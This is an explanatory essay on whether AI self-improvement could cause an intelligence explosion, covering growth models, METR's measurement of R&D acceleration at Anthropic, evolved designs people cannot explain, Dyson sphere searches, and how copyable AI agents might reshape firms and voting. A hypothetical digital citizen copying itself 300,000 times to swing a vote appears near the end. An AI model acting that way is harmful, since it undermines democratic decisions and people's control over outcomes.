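Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With ε = 1, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the infinite series of doublings ends after two years. With ε = 0.1, it ends after about 15 years. With ε = −0.1, there is no explosion, and the fortieth doubling alone takes about 15 years. Real growth would level off before t*, but the equation shows how much depends on whether ε is slightly above or below zero.

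Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a model in which ε equals 1. In this model, the rate at which an AI improves is the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls *recalcitrance*. The philosopher David Thorstad explains in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) that if effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. With his numbers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

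Bostrom based the assumption on Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer power, which he took to have needed roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort grew. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace only by adding far more people and money. This suggests that recalcitrance rises.

AI software may behave differently from chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a *software feedback loop*, in which AI systems improve AI programs without more hardware. The loop speeds up only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the software's performance, and they think the chance of this is roughly even. Most inventions fall well short of that threshold. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, for example, must have helped Xerox's engineers design better photocopiers, but it did not lead to runaway improvement.

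Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, argue that a loop is possible, using estimates from several kinds of software. For linear programming, the 90 per cent interval is 0.82 to 2.42 doublings of performance for each doubling of effort, after a reader's correction of a misplaced decimal point. At the lower end of that range, the loop would fizzle out.

The same reader doubted that adding copies of an AI would help as much as adding human colleagues, since a thousand copies of one gifted engineer would all have her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies could retrain, and that a company hiring a thousand different engineers would have to accept weaker and weaker ones. Both points seem right, but neither person quantified them.

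### A century in a decade

AI can also improve because people keep giving it more resources. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They call the combined quantity *effective compute*, because a better algorithm has the same effect as more chips.

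Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. AI would not necessarily become ten billion times more intelligent, and they leave open whether ability would rise in a straight line, exponentially or somewhere in between. If spending on hardware stopped growing, they would still expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold fall each year, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

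MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent. In their conservative scenario, AI matches the combined effort of human researchers just as training runs stop growing, and no software feedback loop appears. AI research effort still rises about ten-millionfold over the following decade.

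They then calculate that a *technology explosion*, their term for a hundred years of technological progress in ten, would take about 600 times as much research effort as at the start. This allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. At that pace, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

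Once AI could direct robots dexterous enough to replace human hands, machines could build more machines with little human labour, and an *industrial explosion* would follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to start gradually, since people would have to help build the first robots.

### The weakest link

A ten-millionfold increase in thinking looks far more than sufficient when 600-fold would do. Whether it is depends on how well thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that all need one another. With two tasks, their formula is

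Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the outputs of the tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task replaces the other. Setting σ to one half reduces it to

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

Suppose the first task is thinking, the second is testing ideas in a laboratory, and each produces 2 units. Total output is 1 / (½ + ½) = 1. If AI makes the output of thinking infinite, the first fraction becomes 0 and the total only doubles, to 1 / (0 + ½) = 2. If all the former thinkers then went to work in the laboratory and doubled its output, the total would reach 4.

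The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.9, unlimited thinking multiplies the total by 512 even if nobody changes jobs, and at σ = 1 there is no ceiling. The value of σ is the main technical difference between the two sides. When MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical bottlenecks in research, they use a formula equivalent to σ = 1, in which enough thinking can compensate for any fixed number of laboratories. They conclude that an extra tenfold increase in research effort would make up for the bottlenecks. If σ is one half, even an unlimited increase might not be enough. They also try a model in which additional researchers become useless more quickly, and concede that the case "no longer seems clear" under that model.

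They have other replies to the bottleneck argument. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials stayed slow. AI systems could also spend the equivalent of millions of years planning each experiment, and could replace some experiments with simulations. The point about averages holds for fields that can advance separately, but it doesn't help a factory that is waiting for one part. Better planning would surely make each experiment more useful, though nobody knows by how much.

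*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) applies the bottleneck argument to AI itself. If improvements could eliminate nine tenths of an algorithm's running time but not shorten the other tenth, the algorithm would run at most ten times as fast. Thorstad adds that rapid growth often stops. A 1960 model of world population, fitted to centuries of accelerating growth, predicted an infinite population in 2026, but the actual population is about eight billion.

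Thorstad also argues, less convincingly, that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the length of the machine-learning tasks that leading AI systems could complete, which in early 2025 was doubling about every seven months.

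Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but much less growth could still matter a great deal. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a more recent assessment of the philosophical criticism, treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to affect safety.

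The bottleneck model doesn't rule out an explosion either, though bottlenecks can delay one for decades. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last tasks that people do. These figures are preliminary. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may bring the dangers forward while they hold back the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

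### What METR and OpenAI measured

In late 2026 researchers published the first detailed measurements of how much AI was speeding up its own development. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked inside the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

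Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably helped start it in late 2025.

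Outsiders can't fully check this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, used the published report to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR had been more cautious about earlier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the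 July models had crossed an early warning threshold, and agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Cotra's "if" is the condition that ε is positive. A single doubling of speed can't show that it is, because a tool that doubled researchers' productivity only once would produce the same figure. A second doubling that came sooner than the first, with no matching increase in chips or staff, would be evidence of compounding. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That counts against Thorstad's expectation of an early slowdown, but a bottleneck can be hard to see until the rest of the research process has sped up.

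OpenAI's figures show where bottlenecks might appear. In September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. OpenAI published more detailed estimates in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

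Success also depended on the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. In the weak-link model, the lower figure matters more. Thomas Kwa of METR has applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's reports of faster coding. A reader commenting on his analysis argued that if researchers spent half their time on things other than coding, and those things were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

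### Intelligence and omnipotence

METR and OpenAI measured software development, the part of the process that depends least on moving matter. Faster software research could bring robots and automated factories sooner, but the measurements don't show how quickly people or machines could build them.

Genewein and colleagues warn that a superintelligence could not necessarily do everything it could describe. It would be subject to the speed of light, Landauer's limit, and bounds on how fast a given mass can compute and how much information a given space can hold. Some problems would remain too hard to compute, and others have no general method of solution. Machines could not build some arrangements of matter that seem logically possible, and those they could build would take time and energy.

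These limits are so general that, according to Genewein and colleagues, they don't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough, such as long clinical trials, would still have to run in real time.

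## Would people recognise advanced engineering as engineering?

Physics limits what a superintelligence could build, but a good design doesn't have to look like something an engineer would draw. People tend to recognise engineering by its regular shapes, its repeated parts and a layout that somebody can explain. Human designs have these features partly because designers have to break a problem into pieces small enough to think about. Computer searches don't have to do this, and for thirty years they have produced devices that work well but look strange to people. It is harder to test whether people could miss engineering altogether. The closest thing to evidence comes from astronomers' searches for signs of industry elsewhere in the universe.

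### Devices that look wrong

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a computer to evolve a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using 100 logic cells and without the clock that normally keeps a digital circuit in step. The computer began with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and made mutated copies of the best. After a few thousand generations, one circuit worked almost perfectly. Fewer than forty of its cells mattered. Some of these had no wired connection to the rest, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held their outputs constant. It also did worse in another part of the same chip, so it evidently relied on physical quirks of the silicon that digital designers deliberately ignore. Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later worked out much of the mechanism but not all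 of it.

Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center used an evolutionary program to design an antenna that flew on three small satellites in 2006. The program built candidates from instructions to lengthen or bend a wire, and a simulator scored each one's predicted radio pattern. The winner looks like a badly bent paper clip. In tests, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a conventional pair. The engineers could use the standard equations of electromagnetism to calculate how the antenna would behave, but they had no simple explanation for each bend.

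Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University designs the metal structures on wireless chips in a similar way. Engineers usually assemble these from standard templates that they can analyse on paper. Sengupta's group trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of tiny metal pixels would handle radio waves, then searched for patterns that met a specification. In work published at the end of 2024, the search took minutes where people might need weeks. The patterns look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said. He said the software also produced some faulty designs, which human designers had to correct. They could do this without fully understanding how a design worked, because they could test it against its specification.

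### What an explanation costs

The best-documented case concerns gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO, which bounce laser light along four-kilometre arms to measure tiny distortions of space. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) began with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable settings. Some settings effectively remove parts of the grid, so one grid can become an enormous number of different instruments. Their program improved a thousand candidate designs at a time and used about 1.5 million processor-hours.

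It found 50 designs that beat a planned successor to today's LIGO, even after the researchers had tuned that successor for each purpose. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that can see 4.1 times as far covers about 69 times as much space (4.1³), so it could record roughly 69 times as many collisions. These figures all come from simulation.

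Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Rana Adhikari, one of the three researchers, called the first designs "really not comprehensible by people", though he had helped to improve LIGO itself. If a student had brought him one of the later designs, he would have called it ridiculous. His team took months to work out that an extra ring three kilometres long, which circulated the light before it reached the detector, was probably reducing quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari thinks the idea would have made LIGO 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive from the start.

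The alien-looking design therefore rested on physics that people already had. The researchers found this out by removing any part whose absence made little difference, first by computer and then, for three designs, by hand. Most of the designs they studied turned out to share one unusual layout, in which lasers feed the two arms from the side. Simplifying a design could make it perform worse, however. The version of the neutron-star detector that Krenn and colleagues could explain was only half as sensitive as the original, so people who insist on understanding their machines may sometimes have to accept lower performance.

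People may regret accepting a design they don't understand. When Krenn and colleagues scored sensitivity at too few frequencies, their program produced detectors with sharp peaks at the frequencies they had checked. These detectors got excellent scores but were useless to astronomers. A person can catch this kind of fault by understanding the design or by testing it more thoroughly, but either way somebody has to know what the detector is for.

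The most reassuring example is a smaller one. Software from Mario Krenn's group proposed a new way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, so that they would share a single quantum state. The method looked so unlike the established one that Krenn was sure it was a mistake. His group then found that it used an effect from another branch of optics, and proved mathematically that it should work. Physicists in Nanjing built the experiment in 2024, and it worked.

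### Genomes and proofs

In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that an AI model had generated whole genomes for working viruses. The model, Evo, had learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. The researchers asked it for relatives of ΦX174, a virus that infects bacteria and has 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. They tested roughly 300 of the genomes, and 16 produced working viruses. One of these contained a packaging protein from a distant relative, a swap that other scientists had tried and failed to make. Biologists could identify the genes in the new genomes and see in microscope images how the borrowed protein sat inside the virus's shell, but they could not tell from either how the model had arrived at a combination that worked.

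These viruses could pass for natural more easily than any circuit could. One of them differed from its nearest known relative in about 7 per cent of its sequence, as a newly discovered natural virus might. A biologist who found it in a pond, unaware of the experiment, would probably record a new species. Thompson's circuit was harder to explain, but anyone could see it was on a microchip.

A mathematical proof can be completely open to inspection and still be hard to understand. In 1996 a program by William McCune, of Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to settle for about sixty years. The proof was short, but its formulas were unwieldy and had no visible plan, and mathematicians later rewrote it in a form that people could follow. A computer has checked the Navier–Stokes proof that AI agents found in 2026, which shows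 that the theorem is true. To use the idea behind the proof on another problem, mathematicians also need a readable account, though AI may be able to write that too.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In all these cases, people tried to explain a finished product. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the knowledge itself. AlphaZero taught itself chess without studying human games, so it might have ideas that no person has had.

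AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues recorded the activity inside its network along the continuation it chose and along inferior ones. They looked for the simplest pattern that was consistently stronger along the chosen one, and called this a concept. They then kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and apply to new positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, but those weren't necessarily beyond people, since many were probably familiar ideas or applied to a single position. Finally, they dropped concepts that positions from human games could account for just as well as positions from AlphaZero's games could.

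Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the answers and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from none out of 12 to five and another only from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. Their results improved on eight of 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

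In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so the detour, which seems to waste a move, allowed White to give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

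This is good evidence that some superhuman knowledge is within human reach, but the study was very small. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for odd moves. They had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's answers. They also say it isn't obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common, so a player might learn to use an idea that nobody can state. The players were also among the best in the world at a game with fixed rules, and few people could learn a superintelligence's chemistry this way.

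Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason to expect that it gets harder. They tested how well the internal activity of a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level, matched human concepts such as control of the centre. The match was up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play. The test covers only ideas people already have, so it can't show that people would be unable to learn the ideas in the deeper layers.

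Of the four marks of technology, all these designs keep a purpose and a user but lose some intelligibility. Somebody set a goal before the search began, such as telling two tones apart or detecting neutron star collisions, and could reject any design that failed to meet it. Experts have usually worked out part of the explanation afterwards, but they already knew the field and had months to study one device. If a superintelligence redesigned a whole industry every few weeks, people might never catch up.

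### How heat would give industry away

Everyone in those examples knew that a machine had made the design. Astronomers looking for industry around another star would not know whether what they saw had been designed. They would also know nothing about its makers' purposes, so they would have to recognise it by its physical effects.

The effect they trust most is heat. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), the report of a NASA workshop, sets out a civilisation's energy budget as

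α + ε = γ + ν,

where α is the starlight it absorbs, ε is the energy it gets from other sources, γ is the heat it gives off, and ν is the energy it gets rid of in other ways, such as radio beams. If ε and ν are small, γ equals α, and a civilisation that captures half of a star's light must give off half of the star's output as heat.

Better engineering doesn't eliminate waste heat. A more efficient computer does more calculations with each joule, but the joule still becomes heat. A more efficient civilisation is harder to see only if it captures less energy.

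It could also try to make the heat too cold to notice. The surface needed to radiate a power L at an absolute temperature T is

A = L / (σT⁴),

where σ is a constant of nature. A sphere the size of the Earth's orbit that gave off all the Sun's energy would be at about 394 kelvin, or 120 °C, and would glow in the infrared. Halving the temperature takes sixteen times the surface. The reward is small, because an engine that runs on sunlight can turn at most about 95 per cent of it into work if it gives off its heat at 290 kelvin, and about 97.5 per cent at 145 kelvin. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) concludes that builders would stop at a temperature that infrared telescopes can detect.

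That conclusion is weaker for a civilisation that mostly computes. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, so halving the temperature would allow roughly twice as many erasures with the same energy. Doubling the computing for sixteen times the surface is still a poor return, but a patient builder might accept it.

### A hundred thousand galaxies and seven stars

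The widest search looked for civilisations that had spread across whole galaxies. A species that can travel between stars could settle its galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so one might expect most galaxies to be either empty or full. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) used NASA's infrared space telescope WISE to check about 100,000 galaxies. None gave off more than 85 per cent of its starlight as heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared that they could be giving off more than half, but dust that absorbs starlight glows similarly, and the fifty include well-known dusty galaxies such as Arp 220.

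The survey is good evidence that galaxy-wide industries using most of the available light are rare or absent. It provides little evidence about more modest ones, since in most of the sample the heat from a civilisation that used 1 per cent of its galaxy's light would have been hard to distinguish from the heat of dust. Astronomers may be able to tell the two apart in future, because they should look very different in a galaxy's spectrum and in images, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026).

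Searches of single stars can detect smaller industries. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) found that fewer than about two in every 100,000 stars within some 330 light-years could have a nearly complete shell of collectors at about room temperature. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, then looked for partial shells, or Dyson spheres, around five million stars within about a thousand light-years. A swarm of collectors that intercepts a tenth of a star's light should dim the star by a tenth and add an infrared glow as powerful as the light it blocks. The team compared the stars with 220,745 models of this kind and rejected those in dusty clouds, those with faint or doubtful signals, and those whose light overlapped with a neighbour's. The seven that remained were all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and each looked as if something was intercepting between 3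 and 16 per cent of its light.

Later studies have weakened the case for most of the seven candidates. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of them, labelled A, B and G. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) showed that the source near G is the active core of a distant galaxy. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of the stars with those of the infrared light. They found clear background contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A, marginal evidence for E and F, and no obvious sign for D.

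Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a later instalment of *Project Hephaistos*, used James Webb Space Telescope observations to explain D and E. They found a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. WISE had merged the galaxy's infrared light with the star's because its resolution is only 6 to 12 arcseconds. Of the original seven candidates, only A and F still lack a firm explanation, though Zackrisson and colleagues think similar galaxies could explain all seven. Three stars that the project added later also lack a firm explanation.

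The first team had considered this possibility and expected only about two such coincidences. They multiplied the chance that any one star has a suitable galaxy behind it by 200,000, the number of stars that WISE had clearly detected at the relevant wavelengths. But some of those stars were on the list only because a galaxy behind them had made them look bright enough to detect. Multiplying by all five million stars instead gives about 60 coincidences. The team's other checks would have removed most of these, but seven could have got through.

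In this case astronomers mistook nature for possible engineering, and the opposite mistake would be just as easy. Suazo and colleagues point out that their model of a swarm of collectors is mathematically identical to a standard model of a thin disc of dust, so astronomers could not tell the two apart using brightness measurements alone. They could miss a swarm even if it were not especially advanced, because a distant observer with a blurred telescope can overlook ordinary machinery.

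### Engineering that looks like nature

If sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from nature, as Schroeder conjectures, people would never be able to recognise it as engineering. The Technium quotes him as saying that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence is a search for waste heat, waste light and waste radio signals. If successful civilisations produce none, the searches were bound to fail. Schroeder also takes the absence of such signals to show where all technology is heading, including our own.

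The argument works better for signals than for heat. A civilisation could stop leaking radio waves and light, but it could not use a star's energy without giving off heat. Schroeder expects machines to approach thermodynamic equilibrium with their surroundings, but a machine that reached it could do no work. His idea is more plausible for a civilisation that lives on the sunlight its planet already receives. A forest absorbs sunlight and releases it as heat, much as bare rock does, and machines that replaced the forest need not make the planet warmer. Such a civilisation could stay hidden from heat searches, but only by giving up nearly all of its star's energy.

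*Computation Between the Stars* (Centauri Dreams, 2018) describes the physicist Frank Wilczek's argument for why a civilisation might do that. In a computer that takes ten billion steps a second, light travels only about three centimetres during each step, so a mind has to be small for all its parts to share up-to-date information. Wilczek also thinks the most advanced quantum computers would work best in the cold and dark, so the cleverest minds might be tiny and drift unnoticed between the stars.

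A reader of the article objected that a civilisation is not a single agent. Even if nearly everyone preferred the cold, one member who wanted the unused starlight could send out self-copying machines that could cover the galaxy within about a million years. Another reader answered that rivals with faster minds would hold such a member back. The objection seems stronger, because concealment has to succeed everywhere for billions of years and a single exception might be visible from another galaxy. It also counts against Schroeder, unless advanced civilisations are very rare or control their members very strictly.

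The astrophysicist Caleb Scharf went further in *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?*, a plainly playful 2016 essay in Nautilus. He imagined a civilisation that had learned to copy itself into any sufficiently complex material. It might move into dark matter, the unseen substance that makes up about 27 per cent of the universe, where exploding stars could do it less harm. It might store its records in the faint radiation that fills space. Or it might have sped up the expansion of the universe about five billion years ago, since a universe that cools faster is a better place to get rid of heat. His last and strangest suggestion was that the laws of physics are themselves advanced life.

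Scharf concedes that such ideas "might seem wholly untestable", but some of them have testable parts. Physicists could discover, for example, that dark matter has its own forces and a complicated structure. But that would show only that life could exist in dark matter, and an unintelligent form of dark matter would fit the discovery equally well. Schroeder's conjecture has the same weakness, because astronomers would see an empty sky whether every advanced civilisation were perfectly hidden or none existed.

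The two proposals also differ in how much of technology would survive. Schroeder's machines could still have purposes, and users who understood them perfectly well. They would only stop looking separate from their surroundings, and perhaps only to strangers. A visitor, for example, might not notice that a town's marsh is also its waterworks. If Scharf's last suggestion were true, no user would be separate from the thing used, and no one has proposed an observation that could distinguish a designed law of physics from an undesigned one.

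## How populations of AI agents might organise themselves

Superintelligence could change institutions as well as machines. Firms, markets and elections depend on the fact that each person has one body, takes years to train and can't produce an adult copy overnight. None of this is true of software. If AI systems did most of the work and trading, the institutions that suited them might look strange to us.

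### Copying, pausing, speeding up, sharing and merging

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with more computing power. An AI can take in and put out information faster, think faster, hold more in working memory, move from one computer to another, copy itself with its memories intact, and directly pass on what it learns.

Because AI agents can be copied, a firm staffed by them would pay to train a skill only once. A human firm that wants ten thousand tax lawyers has to find ten thousand people who each spent years studying. If training an AI tax lawyer costs $10 million and the firm runs 10,000 copies, training comes to $1,000 a copy, and one more copy costs only hardware and electricity. A rare skill would stay expensive only until enough copies were running, and those copies would also put downward pressure on the wages of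 people who had the skill.

A firm could pause idle AI workers at very little cost and restart them a month later exactly where they left off, so it would have little reason to keep spare staff or make anyone redundant. Contracts would need some rethinking, though. A mind that lent $1,000 at 3 per cent compound interest and then paused for a century would be owed about $19,000 when it restarted, without having experienced any wait.

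*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that running a mind twice as fast would take roughly twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond human ones. The same computers could therefore run one mind at a thousand times human speed or a thousand minds at human speed. A firm would choose the fast mind for work that has to be done in sequence and the thousand minds for work it can divide. Fast minds would also experience long delays when communicating over distance. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like more than a minute to a mind running a thousand times faster than a person, and like more than 18 hours to one running a million times faster. At the higher speed, minds that work closely together would probably have to run in the same building.

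Identical copies could also pool their learning. Training changes the numbers inside a neural network, and copies can average those changes so that each benefits from what all of them did. Genewein and colleagues add that recordings of another agent's experience may not be enough to teach an AI to make decisions, because watching doesn't always show which actions caused which results. Much of a human firm's knowledge is in its employees' heads, but an AI firm could store all of its knowledge in one place, where a thief could take all of it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that a state whose wealth lay mostly in such minds could lose it through a single act of digital piracy.

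Merging raises harder questions. Engineers can average the weights of two networks that began as the same model, but copies that had spent years apart might have contradictory memories. A court would also have to decide whether the merged mind owed the debts of both.

### Hanson's ems and the automated firm

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such a society in detail. Its "ems" are human brains that have been scanned and run as software. Employers copy the most productive ones, so most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people, and copies of the same person form clans whose members trust one another. A busy em can make copies of itself that each do one task and then end or retire to a slower, cheaper speed. Competition between copies pushes wages down to about the cost of running an em.

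Hanson got these results by applying fairly ordinary economics to an unusual kind of worker, and many of them depend only on workers being cheap to copy. Others are less well supported because they depend on his assumptions that brain emulation would come before other human-level AI and that ems would keep human motives. So far, language models have advanced much faster than brain emulation.

Shulman and Bostrom apply similar reasoning to digital minds of any kind. A firm could delete a mind and immediately replace it with the newest version, much as it now updates software. Economic pressure could therefore produce enormous numbers of mature minds with very short lives.

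The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), thinks even people who expect human-level AI soon overlook what AIs gain collectively because firms can copy, merge and scale them. He says these people imagine everyone having a very smart assistant, and asks them to imagine instead a company whose workers and managers are all AIs.

Such a company could have very few layers of management. If each manager can supervise ten people, a firm with a million workers needs six layers, counting the chief executive. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company could remove most of those layers. Copies that shared the chief executive's goals would also need less supervision.

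Copies of an AI agent would also share its mistakes. Suppose a reviewer judges plans correctly nine times in ten. The majority of three independent reviewers will be right about 97 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972). Copies that always make the same errors will be right 90 per cent of the time, however many there are.

Current AI systems tend to produce similar ideas. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which only about 5 per cent of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, sometimes just different instructions for the same model, and the gains often come from working in parallel. They leave open whether near-identical agents can gain more than that from working as a group. If they can, AI societies might resemble one of their sketches, a vast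 collective of similar agents that cooperate closely. Otherwise, their alternative, a market of very different specialists, seems more likely.

An automated firm could still count as technology, because human shareholders would be its users. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, describes companies with human directors and human employees for some tasks, but effectively no human managers. Such directors would control the firm only if they could tell whether its reports were true.

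### Votes and claims

Copying would do more damage to elections than to firms. Suppose 1.5 million people vote on whether to build a dam, with 900,000 against and 600,000 in favour. One digital citizen also favours the dam, and the law gives every mind one vote. If that citizen makes 300,000 copies of itself, the dam wins by a single vote. If it makes a million, the dam wins with 64 per cent. If each copy costs ten cents to run for the day, the narrow victory costs $30,000, and the computers can be used for other work the next day.

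A state could avoid this by refusing to let any digital mind vote. Bostrom and Shulman would find such a blanket ban hard to defend, because they hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They think it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious. They conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds.

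One modification would give each family of copies a single vote to share. The dam would then lose by 900,000 to 600,001. This seems fair on the day of the copying, when the copies agree about everything. But twenty years later, each copy might have its own job, friends and politics, and still have only a millionth of a vote.

Another proposal would make copies wait 18 years before voting. Keeping 300,000 copies running that long, at ten cents a day each, would cost nearly $200 million, though copies that earned their own living would cost their maker nothing. The law would also have to specify whether the 18 years meant calendar time or time as the copy experienced it, because a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 18 years in less than a week.

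Regulating creation avoids these puzzles but requires the state to know what private computers are running. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and suggest a digital inspector with full access, which would report only whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories of the visit. Anyone could check its source code. This would protect privacy better than a human inspector could, as long as the government ran the published program.

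Elections would also seem slow to a mind running a thousand times faster than a person, because four years between votes would feel like 4,000. For human officials, events would move too fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace. If wars and expropriations came once per century of experience, and most minds ran at a thousand times human speed, people would live through ten a year.

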